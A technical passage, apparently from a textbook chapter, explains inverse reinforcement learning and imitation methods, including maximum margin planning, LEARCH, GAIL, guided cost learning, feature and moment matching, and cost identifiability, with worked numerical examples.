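Ratliff and colleagues wanted only to reproduce the demonstrated paths, whether or not the demonstrator was minimising any cost. They did not aim to match the demonstrator's features, because they considered it a strong assumption that a learner could do so. They tested their method, maximum margin planning, on maps made from satellite images and laser scans. Costs learned from one example path along a road kept the planner on roads in a new area, and costs learned from one path among trees kept it among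 trees. They also trained a classifier to choose each next step directly. It predicted 70–85% of the steps correctly, but its paths were poor and its loss on new maps was much larger than that of maximum margin planning.

### LEARCH

The LEARCH algorithm ("learning to search") extends the method to costs that are not weighted sums. It stores the logarithm of the cost as a function s of the features, so the cost exp(s) is always positive, as many path planners require. *An Invitation to Imitation* describes the loop:

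1. Start with s = 0, which gives every map cell a cost of 1.
2. Plan the cheapest path for each demonstration, with the loss adjustment if wanted.
3. List the cells where the plan and the demonstration differ. Label a cell +1 if the plan visits it more often and −1 if the demonstration does.
4. Train an ordinary regression model h to predict these labels from the cells' features, giving more weight to larger differences.
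5. Add αh to s, where α is a step size, and go back to step 2.

Suppose a path through a wood crosses three cells, and the demonstrator takes a road of five cells around it. At first each cell costs 1, so the wood path costs 3, the road costs 5, and the planner goes through the wood. The regression model learns +1 for wood and −1 for road. With α = 0.5, a wood cell then costs 1.65 and a road cell 0.61. The wood path now costs 4.9 and the road 3.0, so the planner takes the road.

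LEARCH stops when the regression model can no longer fit any pattern in the differences between plans and demonstrations. If the model is a least-squares fit over functions that can be added and scaled, this happens exactly when the plans and demonstrations have equal totals for every such function. So LEARCH also ends in feature matching, and the regression model determines which features have to match. *Learning to search* (Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, 2009) applied LEARCH to walking robots, grasp planning and outdoor driving, where the vehicle covered hundreds of kilometres autonomously.

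### When the cost collapses

Planning with a single best path causes problems when demonstrators make different choices in the same context. Suppose four routes have these numbers of steep hills and traffic lights: (1, 4), (4, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). Demonstrators take (2, 2) on 70% of trips and (3, 3) on 30%, so they average (2.3, 2.3). With equal positive weights, the lowest-cost route is always (2, 2). It has 0.3 fewer hills and 0.3 fewer lights than the demonstrators' average, so learning reduces both weights.

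The table follows the rule with no margin, no penalty and a step size of 1, starting from weights of 0.95.

| Step | Weight on each feature | Cheapest route | Change in each weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | (2, 2) | −0.3 |
| 1 | 0.65 | (2, 2) | −0.3 |
| 2 | 0.35 | (2, 2) | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | (2, 2) | −0.3 |
| 4 | −0.25 | (3, 3) | +0.7 |
| 5 | 0.45 | (2, 2) | −0.3 |

The weights then keep crossing zero. With shrinking steps they would settle there, because J is 0.6 times the weight when the weight is positive and has its minimum at zero. In this **cost collapse**, the learned cost approaches the zero cost, for which every route is optimal.

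A match does exist when all the weights are zero, because all four routes then tie and a planner could choose (2, 2) on 70% of trips and (3, 3) on the rest. But a planner that returns one route cannot produce this mixture, and no other weights give both routes the lowest cost. The mixture appears over time instead in the table's example, where every ten steps from step 1 onwards include seven plans of (2, 2) and three of (3, 3), which average exactly (2.3, 2.3). The plans also average out to a match over any other long run of this kind in which the weights stay bounded, because the weights would grow without bound if the residuals did not average out to zero.

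The maximum-entropy fit avoids the collapse. It puts a weight of 0.847 on each feature and gives (2, 2) a probability of 49%, (3, 3) 9%, and the other two routes 21% each. These average (2.3, 2.3), although the two routes that no demonstrator took get 42% of the probability.

A margin can also prevent collapse. In their 2026 textbook, Gammelli and colleagues write that maximum margin planning still finds an informative reward from imperfect demonstrations, because it penalizes violations of the margin rather than forbidding them. In the four-route example, whether the margin prevents collapse depends on how consistent the demonstrators are. With a loss of 1 for any route other than the demonstrated one, and no penalty on the weights, J is lowest at weights of 1. But J is only 10% lower there than at weights of zero, and if the share of trips on (2, 2) falls below two thirds, the minimum moves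 back to zero. Even with weights of 1, the ordinary planner always takes (2, 2), so it does not match the demonstrators' average.

As another remedy, *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) proposes collecting some trajectories from a policy known to be worse. Among the rewards consistent with the demonstrations, the learner then picks the one that most separates the demonstrator from this policy. In the paper's experiments, a few poor trajectories were enough to find a usable reward.

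### A game between a policy and a cost

Adversarial methods start from the policy instead. As in Syed and Schapire's game, the learner chooses a policy, and an opponent chooses a cost that makes it look as bad as possible. The **worst-case moment gap** extends the earlier formula for excess cost from weighted sums to any class C of possible costs:

gap(π) = max over c in C of ( E_π[c] − E_D[c] )

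E_π and E_D are the average total costs of the learner's and the demonstrator's trajectories. If C contains the negative of each of its costs, the gap is zero only when the two averages are equal for every cost in C.

For weighted sums of features with weights of length at most 1, Ho and colleagues give the opponent's best choice in closed form:

λ = r / ‖r‖, where r = μ(π) − μ_D

If the learner always takes (2, 2), r is (−0.3, −0.3), the weights are (−0.71, −0.71) and the gap (the length of r) is 0.42. These weights reward hills and traffic lights because they are chosen only to distinguish the learner from the demonstrator, as in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. As the learner approaches a match, r shrinks and its direction depends increasingly on sampling noise, so the opponent's last cost may be a poor guide to the demonstrator's preferences.

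The limit on the length of λ is essential if the policy stays fixed, because the opponent's objective, λ · r, then grows in proportion to the weights. If the learner kept taking (2, 2), a thousand steps of size 1 would lower each weight by 300, and the weights would never stop falling. *Moment Matching, GANs, and all that* recommends limiting the size of each step or keeping the cost close to earlier solutions. Replanning also limits the growth, because the planner in the four-route example switches to (3, 3) as soon as the weights become negative.

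Swamy and colleagues use the same game to relate the methods. In maximum margin planning, LEARCH and the maximum-entropy method, the cost changes gradually and the planner re-solves the problem after each change. Other methods change the policy gradually and re-optimise the cost each time. Both approaches can reach a near-match, but a planner that re-solves the problem each time tends to jump between policies, as it did between (2, 2) and (3, 3). The learner must then either average over all the policies or add an entropy term, which gives a single policy that randomises its choices.

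Ho and colleagues trained a learner in a driving simulator to imitate three human driving styles by changing its policy gradually. The learner had 610 sensor readings covering road edges, nearby cars and its own motion.

| Style | Human speed (km/h) | Learner speed (km/h) | Human seconds behind a car | Learner seconds behind a car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 158.2 | 147.8 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
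| Evasive | 149.5 | 110.4 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Tailgating | 115.3 | 97.6 | 99.5 | 71.4 |

Ho and colleagues judged the behaviour to be human-like, and the tailgating policy spends far more time behind other cars than the other policies do. But the evasive policy drove 26% slower than the human. The learner was trained to match a set of features, not the summary statistics in the table, so it could match those features well and still leave gaps like this.

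### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Linear costs work only if someone has chosen suitable features. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, let the cost take a separate value for each state-action pair. They describe a policy by its **occupancy measure** ρ(s, a), the expected discounted number of times it takes action a in state s. This is a feature expectation in which each pair has its own feature.

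A cost this flexible would fit every accident of the recordings, so Ho and Ermon add a penalty ψ(c) that discourages some costs or rules them out. They prove that learning a penalised cost by maximum causal entropy, and then finding the soft-optimal policy for it, gives the policy that minimises:

ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_D) − H_causal(π)

ψ*(x) = max over c of [ ∑ x(s, a) c(s, a) − ψ(c) ]

So ψ* is the worst-case gap, less the penalty on the cost that reveals it. The choice of penalty determines what the learner has to match:

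- **No penalty.** The learner must match every occupancy exactly. With a few recordings, it could never take an action in a state unless the recordings contained that pair.
- **Only weighted sums of chosen features, with weights of length at most 1.** This gives Abbeel and Ng's feature matching.
- **The adversarial penalty.** This allows any negative cost but penalises costs close to zero on the demonstrator's state–action pairs. The gap becomes (up to a constant) the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference between distributions that is zero only when they are equal.

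The entropy term can prevent an exact match when the size of the weights is limited. In the four-route example, the maximum-entropy weights are 0.847 each, so the weight vector has length 1.20. If the length cannot exceed 1, the weights are only 0.71 each and the learner averages 2.33 hills instead of 2.3. Ho and Ermon note that relaxing the limit recovers the original matching problem.

To minimise the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the algorithm trains a classifier D(s, a) to estimate the probability that a pair came from the learner and not the demonstrator. The classifier maximises:

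E_π[log D] + E_D[log(1 − D)]

The best possible classifier is D = ρ_π / (ρ_π + ρ_D), and the learner treats log D as its cost. A pair that the learner visits three times as often as the demonstrator has D = 0.75 and a cost of −0.29. A pair it visits a third as often has D = 0.25 and a lower cost of −1.39, so the learner is pushed to visit it more often. The algorithm alternates between updating the classifier on fresh trajectories and taking a small step to improve the policy.

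At an exact match, D is one half everywhere and every pair has the same cost of −0.69, so the cost would not help a planner in a new town. The useful result is the policy, which in practice matches the demonstrations only as closely as the classifier can detect differences. This objective is still used, for instance in *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), which restates it as matching occupancy measures with an entropy term.

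Ho and Ermon compared the adversarial method with cloning and with two linear-cost methods, one based on Abbeel and Ng's costs and the other on Syed and Schapire's. The nine simulated tasks ranged from balancing a pole to making a humanoid walk. On the three simplest tasks, the linear methods mostly came close to the demonstrator. On a four-legged "ant", they did worse than choosing actions at random. The adversarial method almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance on the harder tasks. On the humanoid, it equalled the demonstrator with every amount of data tested, while cloning never exceeded 60% of the demonstrator's performance.

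The poor results on the ant suggest that the chosen features could not capture what made the demonstrations good. On a reaching task, however, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than the adversarial method. Cloning also does not have to act in the environment during training, while the adversarial method needed about as much interaction with it as the reinforcement learning that had produced the demonstrators.

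### When the cost is a neural network

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, keep the maximum-entropy model but replace the weighted sum with a neural network cθ(τ), where θ stands for all its parameters. Trajectories still have probabilities proportional to exp(−cθ(τ)). Without extra penalties, the likelihood stops improving when:

E_p[ ∇θ cθ(τ) ] = E_D[ ∇θ cθ(τ) ]

E_p is the average under the model, and ∇θ cθ lists how much the cost would change with a small change in each parameter. This list is the features themselves when the cost is a weighted sum of features, but when the cost is a neural network, the learned parameters also influence which quantities must match.

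A cost with one hidden unit might be a · max(0, minutes − b), which applies only after b minutes. Its derivative with respect to a is the number of minutes beyond b. Its derivative with respect to b is −a for trips longer than b minutes and 0 for shorter ones. So if a isn't zero, the learner must match both the average overrun and the share of trips that overrun. In the earlier ferry example, the demonstrator took 8 or 12 minutes equally often and the learner always took 10. With b = 11, the average overruns would differ by 0.5 minutes and the shares of trips that overrun by 0.5, although the average trip times were equal.

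The condition can hold even when the learned behaviour does not match the demonstrations. For example, if the cost is θ² times the number of turns, its derivative with respect to θ is 2θ times the number of turns. This is zero at θ = 0 however anyone drives, so learning that starts there never changes θ. Training a network can also get stuck at a local optimum, which cannot happen with a weighted sum of features.

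In guided cost learning, the robot runs its current controller, and the learner uses these trials to estimate the model's average and update the cost. The learner then improves the controller for the new cost, and the cycle repeats. Because the trials don't follow the model's distribution exactly, the learner weights each trial τ by exp(−cθ(τ)) divided by its probability under the controllers used so far. Finn and colleagues found that the method did not recover good costs without this correction for the controllers' probabilities.

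When each update uses few trials, the cost can again become unbounded, because a flexible network can keep lowering the cost of the demonstrations without affecting the trials. The estimated likelihood then rises without limit. Finn and colleagues report that this often happened. They prevented it by adding the demonstrations to the set of trials, so that lowering the cost of the demonstrations also raises the estimated normalising constant Z.

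They tested the method on a PR2 robot with 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task. In one task, the robot placed a plate in a dish rack, and in the other it poured almonds into a cup that it had to locate by camera. The comparison method also learned a neural-network cost, but from a fixed distribution of trials.

| Task | Comparison method | Guided cost learning: its own controller | Guided cost learning: new controller from the learned cost |
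|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a plate | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

A simpler cost without hidden layers never succeeded at pouring. The last column matters more for inverse optimal control because it shows whether the learned cost can be reused. For pouring, the cost usually could not be reused. According to Finn and colleagues, this is because the cost describes the demonstrations only locally, so a match near them does not ensure a sensible cost elsewhere.

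### Which averages protect against long-run errors?

The averages discussed so far are of costs or features along whole trajectories. Swamy and colleagues call these averages reward moments and compare them with moments of **action values**, the expected total reward from an action onwards. A learner can match action values in the states the demonstrator visited (off-policy) or in the states the learner itself reaches (on-policy).

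Let each step's reward lie between −1 and 1, let H be the number of steps, and let ε be the worst average gap per step, after scaling the functions to a common range. The worst possible loss of performance is then:

| What the learner matches | What it needs | Bound | With H = 100 and ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward moments | Practice in the environment | 2εH | 0.2 |
| Off-policy action values | Recordings only | 2εH² | 20 |
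| On-policy action values | Practice, and a demonstrator who answers questions | εκH | 0.1κ |

The recoverability constant κ is an upper bound on how much a single action can change the demonstrator's expected total from then on. It is about 1 if the demonstrator can undo any mistake in one step, and proportional to H if a mistake can ruin the rest of the run. In the second case, the on-policy bound also grows quadratically in H.

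Swamy and colleagues illustrate the difference with a cliff. Suppose the learner walks off the cliff at the first of 100 steps in one run out of ten, and each step at the bottom costs 1. Off-policy matching measures a disagreement of 0.1 at the first step and none later, because the demonstrator was never at the bottom. The average gap is only 0.001, but the expected cost is about 10. Reward moments also include the time spent at the bottom, so the gap in them is about 0.1 per step.

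Matching reward moments gives the stronger guarantee but requires a harder search. In the earlier example of a journey with three choices at each of 20 junctions, the learner may have to consider every route if the routes never rejoin. Matching action values at fixed states requires comparing only the three choices at each junction, or 60 in all.

The choice of moments also determines which differences the learner can ignore. Swamy and colleagues simulated a drone flying through a forest, where the demonstrator passed trees on either side. With DAgger, in which the demonstrator supplies corrections, the learned policy averaged the left and right turns and the drone hit the first tree. With their on-policy method, which used moments that measured whether the drone avoided the tree regardless of direction, the drone made it through the forest.

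### Matching without an adversary

AdRIL, another method from Swamy and colleagues, calculates its cost directly, without an opponent. A state–action pair costs more if it resembles the learner's past behaviour and less if it resembles the demonstrations. AdRIL outperformed generative adversarial imitation learning in every simulated control task they tested, and on one task it needed far less data than cloning to find a strong policy.

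*Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) updates the policy without optimising a separate cost. The **successor features** of a state and action are the expected discounted totals of all features from there onwards:

M(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γ E[ M(s′, a′) ]

In the drive across town, with no discount, the successor features on entering River Road are (11, 1), because the driver spends nine minutes and makes one crossing turn there, then spends two minutes on Station Road. Averaged over starting states and first actions, successor features equal the feature expectation μ(π), so a learner can reduce the residual r directly by matching them.

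Minimizing ½‖r‖² resembles the adversarial methods. To reduce ½‖r‖² fastest, a policy should move in the direction that most reduces its expected cost under weights λ = r. These weights have the same direction as the opponent's best weights in the linear game but can differ in length. A formula gives them, so there is no need to train an opponent, and they are zero at a match.

The successor-feature method learns the features φ along with the policy. Equal performance is then guaranteed only if the learned features can express the demonstrator's reward, which the paper acknowledges is generally impossible to ensure without inside information. The features also need their own training objective, because a feature with the same value everywhere would match for any two policies whose runs have the same length. Jelassi and colleagues avoid this problem by taking their features from a frozen network.

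## What does a feature match leave undetermined?

A feature match fixes the averages of the chosen features in the environment where the demonstrations took place, but leaves open which cost function produced the behaviour. A cost function that matches there may fail in another environment. The match also does not show how good the demonstrator was or how the behaviour varies around its averages.

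### Many costs for one behaviour

Suppose a driver on a two-lane road repeatedly chooses a lane for the next step, and chooses the right lane 80% of the time, whichever lane the car is in. The cost has two features: φ₁ is 1 if the driver chooses the left lane, and φ₂ is 1 if the car is already in the left lane. With a discount of 0.9, choosing left costs λ₁ now and λ₂ one step later, so its extra cost is:

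d = λ₁ + 0.9λ₂

In the maximum-entropy model, the driver chooses the right lane with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which is 80% when d = 1.39. Weights of (1.39, 0) give this value of d, as do (0, 1.54), (0.74, 0.72) and infinitely many others. Longer recordings from the same road don't narrow down the weights, because every choice of the left lane puts the car there one step later. Apart from the starting lane's contribution, the discounted total of φ₂ is therefore always 0.9 times that of φ₁, so a learner that matches one feature also matches the other.

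Cao and colleagues describe every cost that fits a given policy. In terms of costs, and for the maximum-entropy model used here, their result is:

c(s, a) = −log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ ∑ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V can assign any number to each state. Each choice of V gives a different cost with the same policy π, and no other costs give that policy. With n states and k actions, a cost has nk entries, but the policy has only n(k − 1) independent numbers, so n remain undetermined. The two-lane road has two states, so two numbers are free. One adds the same constant to every cost, which never affects behaviour, and the other is λ₂.

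The V terms resemble **potential shaping**, which adds Ψ(s) − γΨ(s′) to the cost of each move from s to s′, for any function Ψ. Along a trajectory these additions cancel, except for the value at the starting state, which the driver can't change. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics, provided the added cost depends on the state actually reached. In the two-lane example, λ₁ applies to the choice of lane, so the different weights are equivalent only if choosing the left lane always puts the car in that lane.

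### Demonstrations from several environments

A second driver with the same cost but a discount of 0.5 gives a second equation, d = λ₁ + 0.5λ₂. If this driver chooses the right lane 75% of the time, d is 1.10, and the only weights that satisfy both equations are (0.74, 0.72). A change in the dynamics can also separate the weights. If roadworks force half the cars that choose the left lane into the right one, d becomes λ₁ + 0.45λ₂ with the original discount.

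| Weights (λ₁, λ₂) | Right lane, original road | Right lane, discount 0.5 | Right lane, roadworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.39, 0) | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| (0.74, 0.72) | 80% | 75% | 74% |
| (0, 1.54) | 80% | 68% | 67% |

Cao and colleagues prove that the behaviour of two demonstrators with the same cost determines that cost up to a constant, if their discount factors or dynamics differ in a suitable way. One demonstrator can be enough if the task has a known end and the cost is the same at every step. On the last step the driver has no future to consider, so the choice depends only on λ₁, whereas one step earlier it depends on both weights.

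Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that a computer can run. Each demonstrator's policy leaves one unknown V per state, so two demonstrators and n states give 2n unknowns. Setting the two formulas for the cost equal gives one linear equation for every state and action. The cost is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2n − 1, meaning that 2n − 1 of them are independent. A 100-state grid passed the test when the chance of a random move was 40% for one demonstrator and 20% for the other. It also passed when the demonstrators differed only in their discount.

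A learner cannot identify some costs, however many demonstrators it observes. A driver may dislike rain, but no choice of road changes the weather, so the dislike never affects the route. Rolland and colleagues prove that the full cost is never identifiable when the state includes a variable that the demonstrator's actions cannot affect, unless the learner restricts the form of the cost.

One way to identify the cost is to restrict it to a few known features. In a model of a firm's investments with 400 states, productivity varied independently of the firm's actions, and two demonstrators gave a rank of 552 when identification needed 799. When Rolland and colleagues restricted the cost to three known features, the same demonstrators determined all three weights exactly. However, the missing information comes from the choice of features, which may be wrong. On the two-lane road, a learner with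 only φ₁ would find a unique weight of 1.39, even if the driver cared only about φ₂.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of ambiguity about the reward. **Representational** ambiguity covers differences that never affect behaviour, such as an added constant or the unit of reward. (The unit has no effect because they assume an optimal demonstrator. In the maximum-entropy model, it does affect behaviour.) **Experimental** ambiguity covers differences that another environment would reveal, so a learner that can choose its environments can reduce it.

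In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. Another square, y, might have a smaller reward, but the agent's paths don't show whether it does. Moving the walls can reveal that reward. With a discount factor of 0.8 per step, if the agent settles at y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11, then y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, as much as x.

An experimenter who could set the dynamics freely would need very few environments. Amin and Singh first find the best and worst states by letting the agent choose between pairs. They then have the agent choose between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and the worst, adjusting the odds by binary search. One experiment can test many states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε) for d states and an error of ε. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 21 experiments are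 enough.

Amin and Singh consider such complete control unrealistic, so they also tested 10-by-10 mazes in which the experimenter could only place walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, the inferred reward for at least one square was off by more than 5, even in the best of many combinations of maze and settings.

### Using the cost in a new environment

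The roadworks column of the table shows why the ambiguity matters. A learner that learned the weights (1.39, 0) would predict that the driver chooses the right lane 80% of the time during roadworks. If the true weights are (0, 1.54), the driver does so only 67% of the time, even though both costs matched the demonstrations perfectly on the original road. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who pointed out that people's decision rules change when policies change. Cao and colleagues cite it as the reason a cost that only reproduces the observed behaviour may not be enough.

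But a cost can transfer to a new environment without being identified. Rolland and colleagues ask whether observing a third demonstrator, in the new environment, could narrow the set of possible costs. If it could not, every cost that fits the first two demonstrators also leads to an optimal policy in the new environment. Otherwise, at least one of those costs leads to a worse policy there. They can check this with another rank calculation before anyone acts in the new environment, as long as its dynamics are known.

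One test of this used a grid where wind pushes the agent one square in a random direction at each step. The agent can't affect the wind, so the cost is not identifiable. After four demonstrators with different wind patterns, further demonstrators added no information, and a policy trained on the recovered cost was optimal under a new pattern. In the investment example, the recovered cost also transferred without the three features, to an environment where productivity varied far more than in either demonstration.

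These results assume that the learner knows each demonstrator's policy in every state. Recordings cover only some states, and Gleave and Toyer note that some differences between rewards change the optimal policy only in states the demonstrations never reached. If none of the recorded drivers drove on ice, the recordings cannot show how a driver would trade time against the risk of skidding.

### Learning from surprises

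*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers a learner that acts for the same person in one task after another. The learner knows each task's own reward, such as that for completing a parking manoeuvre, but not the person's general preferences, such as not boxing in the neighbouring cars. It proposes a policy for each task. If the policy's loss is above a tolerance ε, the person is surprised and demonstrates the right behaviour.

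Suppose the learner's data show only that avoiding a crossing turn is worth between 0 and 8 minutes to a driver, and its estimate is the midpoint, 4. In a new town, a detour would avoid one such turn but add 3 minutes, so the learner proposes it. The driver objects and takes the direct road. Avoiding the turn must therefore be worth less than 3 minutes, and the learner lowers its estimate to 1.5. If the driver had accepted the detour, the learner would have received no demonstration and its estimate would have stayed at 4.

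With several unknown weights, the learner keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) that contains all the weights still possible, and plans with the weights at its centre. After a surprise, the demonstrated policy must be better than the proposed one under the true weights, although it looked no better under the central ones. This rules out at least half the ellipsoid. The learner then fits the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half and continues. With d features and weights between −1 and 1, the number of surprises is at most:

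2d(d + 1) · log(4√d / ε)

For ε = 0.1, this is about 48 surprises with two features and about 1,065 with ten. It doesn't depend on the number of states or tasks, and the tasks can come in any order, even one an adversary chose to cause mistakes. Amin and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any method will have a number of surprises at least proportional to d · log(1/ε).

The bound limits mistakes but doesn't guarantee that the learner finds the true weights. If every task is the same, the learner can act well after one demonstration while most of the person's preferences stay unknown. The method also needs a person who can recognise a bad proposal. If that person demonstrates single trajectories instead of complete policies, each one should start from the state where the learner went wrong, because a new trajectory from the usual start might never reach it. With single trajectories,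 the bound also grows with 1/ε².

### Noisy data

Even when only one cost function fits the demonstrator's true averages, the learner has to estimate it from a limited number of recordings. For a maximum-entropy model with one feature, the standard error of the weight is about 1/√(N × variance), where N is the number of recorded trips and the variance is the feature's. In the hospital example, the weight was 0.83 and the variance 0.48, so the standard error is about 0.29 with 25 trips and 0.03 with 2,500.

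Combining similar environments can magnify these errors. On the two-lane road, λ₂ is the difference between the two values of d divided by the difference between the discounts. If the two values of d are off by 0.05 in opposite directions, the error in λ₂ is 0.25 with discounts of 0.9 and 0.5, but 1 with discounts of 0.9 and 0.8. For this reason, Cao and colleagues warn that their equations need to be well conditioned.

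An estimator is **consistent** if it converges to the right answer as the data grow. Wang, Zhang and Ringh (2025), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems*, prove a consistency result for systems with random disturbances, known dynamics and a cost that is a weighted sum of known features. Their method doesn't match feature averages. For a candidate cost, it considers the excess:

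ψ(s, a) = λ · φ(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s)

If V is the lowest expected cost from each state, ψ is the extra cost of taking action a once and acting optimally afterwards. It is zero for optimal actions and positive for all others. The method searches for λ and V together, keeping ψ nonnegative everywhere and minimising its average over the recorded actions. It also requires ψ to total at least 1 over all states and actions, which excludes a cost function that is zero everywhere. Approximating the unknown functions with polynomials makes the problem convex, and the method does not need a planner.

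Wang and colleagues prove that the average excess of the demonstrator's actions falls to zero as the number of recordings and the polynomial degrees increase, so the demonstrator is optimal under the learned cost in the limit. The learned weights converge to the true weights only if the true weights are the unique solution up to scale. For example, if the demonstrator's control is always zero, the costs a² and a⁴ explain it equally well, and no amount of data would distinguish them. Wang and colleagues leave the conditions for a unique solution to future research.

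In a simulation of an inverted pendulum, the true weights on squared angle, squared speed and squared control were 100, 10 and 1. With about 100 one-step recordings, the error in the learned weights was about 5% for low-degree polynomials and 2% for higher degrees. More data did not reduce the error further, because the polynomials had become the limiting factor.

Another test of the method used a pendulum model that was wrong by 5% in two of its terms. The pendulum started at 3 radians, outside the range of −2 to 2 radians where the recordings began. A controller using the learned cost performed better than a neural network trained by behavioural cloning. This was a single run, so it illustrates the advantage of a learned cost in unfamiliar states but doesn't show how often that advantage occurs.

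### Imperfect demonstrators

A learner that matches the features also reproduces the demonstrator's mistakes on average. Suppose a driver cares only about time but forgets to turn off on one trip in twenty and takes a 20-minute road instead of a 10-minute one. The average trip is 10.5 minutes. The maximum-entropy model matches this average with a weight of 0.29 per minute, and it also takes the long road on one trip in twenty. An ordinary planner using the same cost would always take the shorter road.

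Gleave and Toyer explain that the entropy term lets the model treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes. But the model makes a mistake less likely the more time it adds to the trip, whereas a driver's chance of forgetting a turn doesn't depend on the time lost. In another town, where the roads take 10 and 12 minutes, the model would predict the faster road on 64% of trips, but a driver who forgets one turn in twenty would take it on 95%. More recordings from the first town would not correct the prediction, because the estimate has already converged to 0.29.

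Consistent mistakes do more damage. A driver who wrongly believes that High Street is closed will never use it. If the learner's model has the street open, it can only account for this by assigning a cost to some feature of the road, such as its two crossing turns. A planner using that cost would avoid crossing turns in every town. The earlier methods that let a learner outperform its demonstrator would help only if someone already knew which features were bad.

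Learning a cost therefore requires a **behavioural model**, a function that gives the policy a demonstrator would follow for each possible cost. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider it practically impossible for a simple model to capture fully how human behaviour depends on preferences. They analyse how much error in the model different methods can tolerate. All the formulas above assume that the demonstrator discounts the future by a fixed factor per step. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) applies the same approach to agents who do not.

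### Left or right of an obstacle

Suppose an obstacle stands in the middle of a wide track, at position 0. Demonstrators pass it on the left (−1) or the right (+1) equally often, so their average position is 0. If position is the only feature, a learner that drives into the obstacle every time matches their average exactly.

Adding squared position as a feature rules this out, because the demonstrators average 1 and the learner averages 0. But it doesn't keep the car away from the obstacle. If the car can take any position, the maximum-entropy distribution with these two averages is a bell curve centred on 0. If the car crashes whenever it comes within 0.5 of the centre, it would crash on 38% of runs. The learned cost is x²/2, where x is the position, so a planner that minimises it would crash every time.

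Adding the fourth power of position, x⁴, as a feature solves the problem. Its average is 1 for the demonstrators and 3 for the bell curve. The demonstrators' average x⁴ equals the square of their average x², which is possible only if x² never varies, so every run must pass at exactly −1 or +1 to match both averages. A feature equal to 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise would be simpler, but someone would have to think of including it.

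Arenz, Abdulsamad and Neumann (2016), in *Optimal Control and Inverse Optimal Control by Distribution Matching*, match distributions directly. They argue that the variance is worth matching as well as the mean, because the variance shows where accuracy matters. A person putting a peg in a hole may move quite differently on each attempt, but the peg always ends up in nearly the same place.

Their learner minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of difference between distributions, from its own distribution of positions p to the demonstrator's distribution q at each time step. It also maximises the entropy of its actions, and β sets the importance of the match. The resulting cost of a position y is:

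cost(y) = β( log p(y) − log q(y) ) + constant

The cost rises at positions that the learner visits more often than the demonstrator does. If p and q were identical, the cost would be the same everywhere, so any useful cost leaves a small mismatch between them, which shrinks as β grows. The method doesn't need recordings of the demonstrator's actions. Arenz and colleagues report that their update rule can be several orders of magnitude more efficient than following the gradient.

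In principle, q could have one peak on each side of the obstacle, which would make the cost at the centre very high. But Arenz and colleagues use normal distributions, for which the cost is quadratic. A normal distribution fitted to the demonstrators at the obstacle has mean 0 and variance 1, which is the same bell curve as before.

Matching the full distribution at every time step still doesn't determine how one step relates to another. Suppose the track has two obstacles, and half the demonstrators pass both on the left while the other half pass both on the right. A learner that picks a side at random at each obstacle matches the demonstrators' distribution of positions beside each one, but it crosses the track between them on half its runs, which no demonstrator did.

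## Does a match on average hold in each context?

A match on average can also hide differences between contexts. A learner can match a driver's averages over all trips while driving too fast in some places and too slowly in others, because the usual learning rule sums these errors, which can cancel out.

*Moment Matching, GANs, and all that* describes two goals for imitation. The stronger goal is for the learner's distribution over trajectories to be close to the demonstrator's in each context. The weaker goal, which the chapter mostly uses, is for the two distributions to be close after averaging over contexts. The Pittsburgh taxi model also used the weaker goal when it fitted one set of weights to trips with many different destinations.

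### One gradient for all contexts

Let z be the context and P(z) the share of recordings made in it. The residual within that context is the model's feature expectation there minus the demonstrator's:

r(z) = E_p[φ | z] − μ̂(z)

If every context shares the same weights λ, the log-likelihood of all the recordings is an average of the log-likelihoods in each context. Its gradient is therefore an average of the residuals:

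∇ℓ(λ) = ∑ P(z) r(z)

Learning stops when this sum is zero. It is zero if every context matches, but also if positive residuals in some contexts offset negative ones in others.

A learner with the same weights in every context can still behave differently in each. If the weights make a crossing turn count as 3.5 minutes of travel, a planner will accept a two-minute detour to avoid one but refuse a five-minute detour. If the driver follows a maximum-entropy model with one set of weights, those weights match the driver in every context. Mismatches arise when the driver's trade-off changes with the context and the features cannot express the change.

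### Schools and open roads

Suppose a driver chooses to drive fast or slowly on each trip. Half the trips are near schools, where the driver goes fast 10% of the time, and the other half are on open roads, where the driver goes fast 90% of the time. The model's only feature is speed, equal to 1 for fast and 0 for slow, so it predicts fast driving with probability 1/(1 + e^λ) in both places.

| | Near schools | Open roads | All trips |
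|---|---|---|---|
| Driver goes fast | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Model goes fast | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Residual | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

The match on average is exact when λ = 0, so learning stops there. The learned cost function gives speed no weight, although speed matters a great deal to this driver in both contexts. More recordings would not help, because the likelihood has its only maximum at λ = 0.

The match also depends on the mix of trips. If the driver moves to a district where only 20% of trips pass schools, the driver's average rises to 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 90% = 74%. The model still predicts 50%, so the averages differ too.

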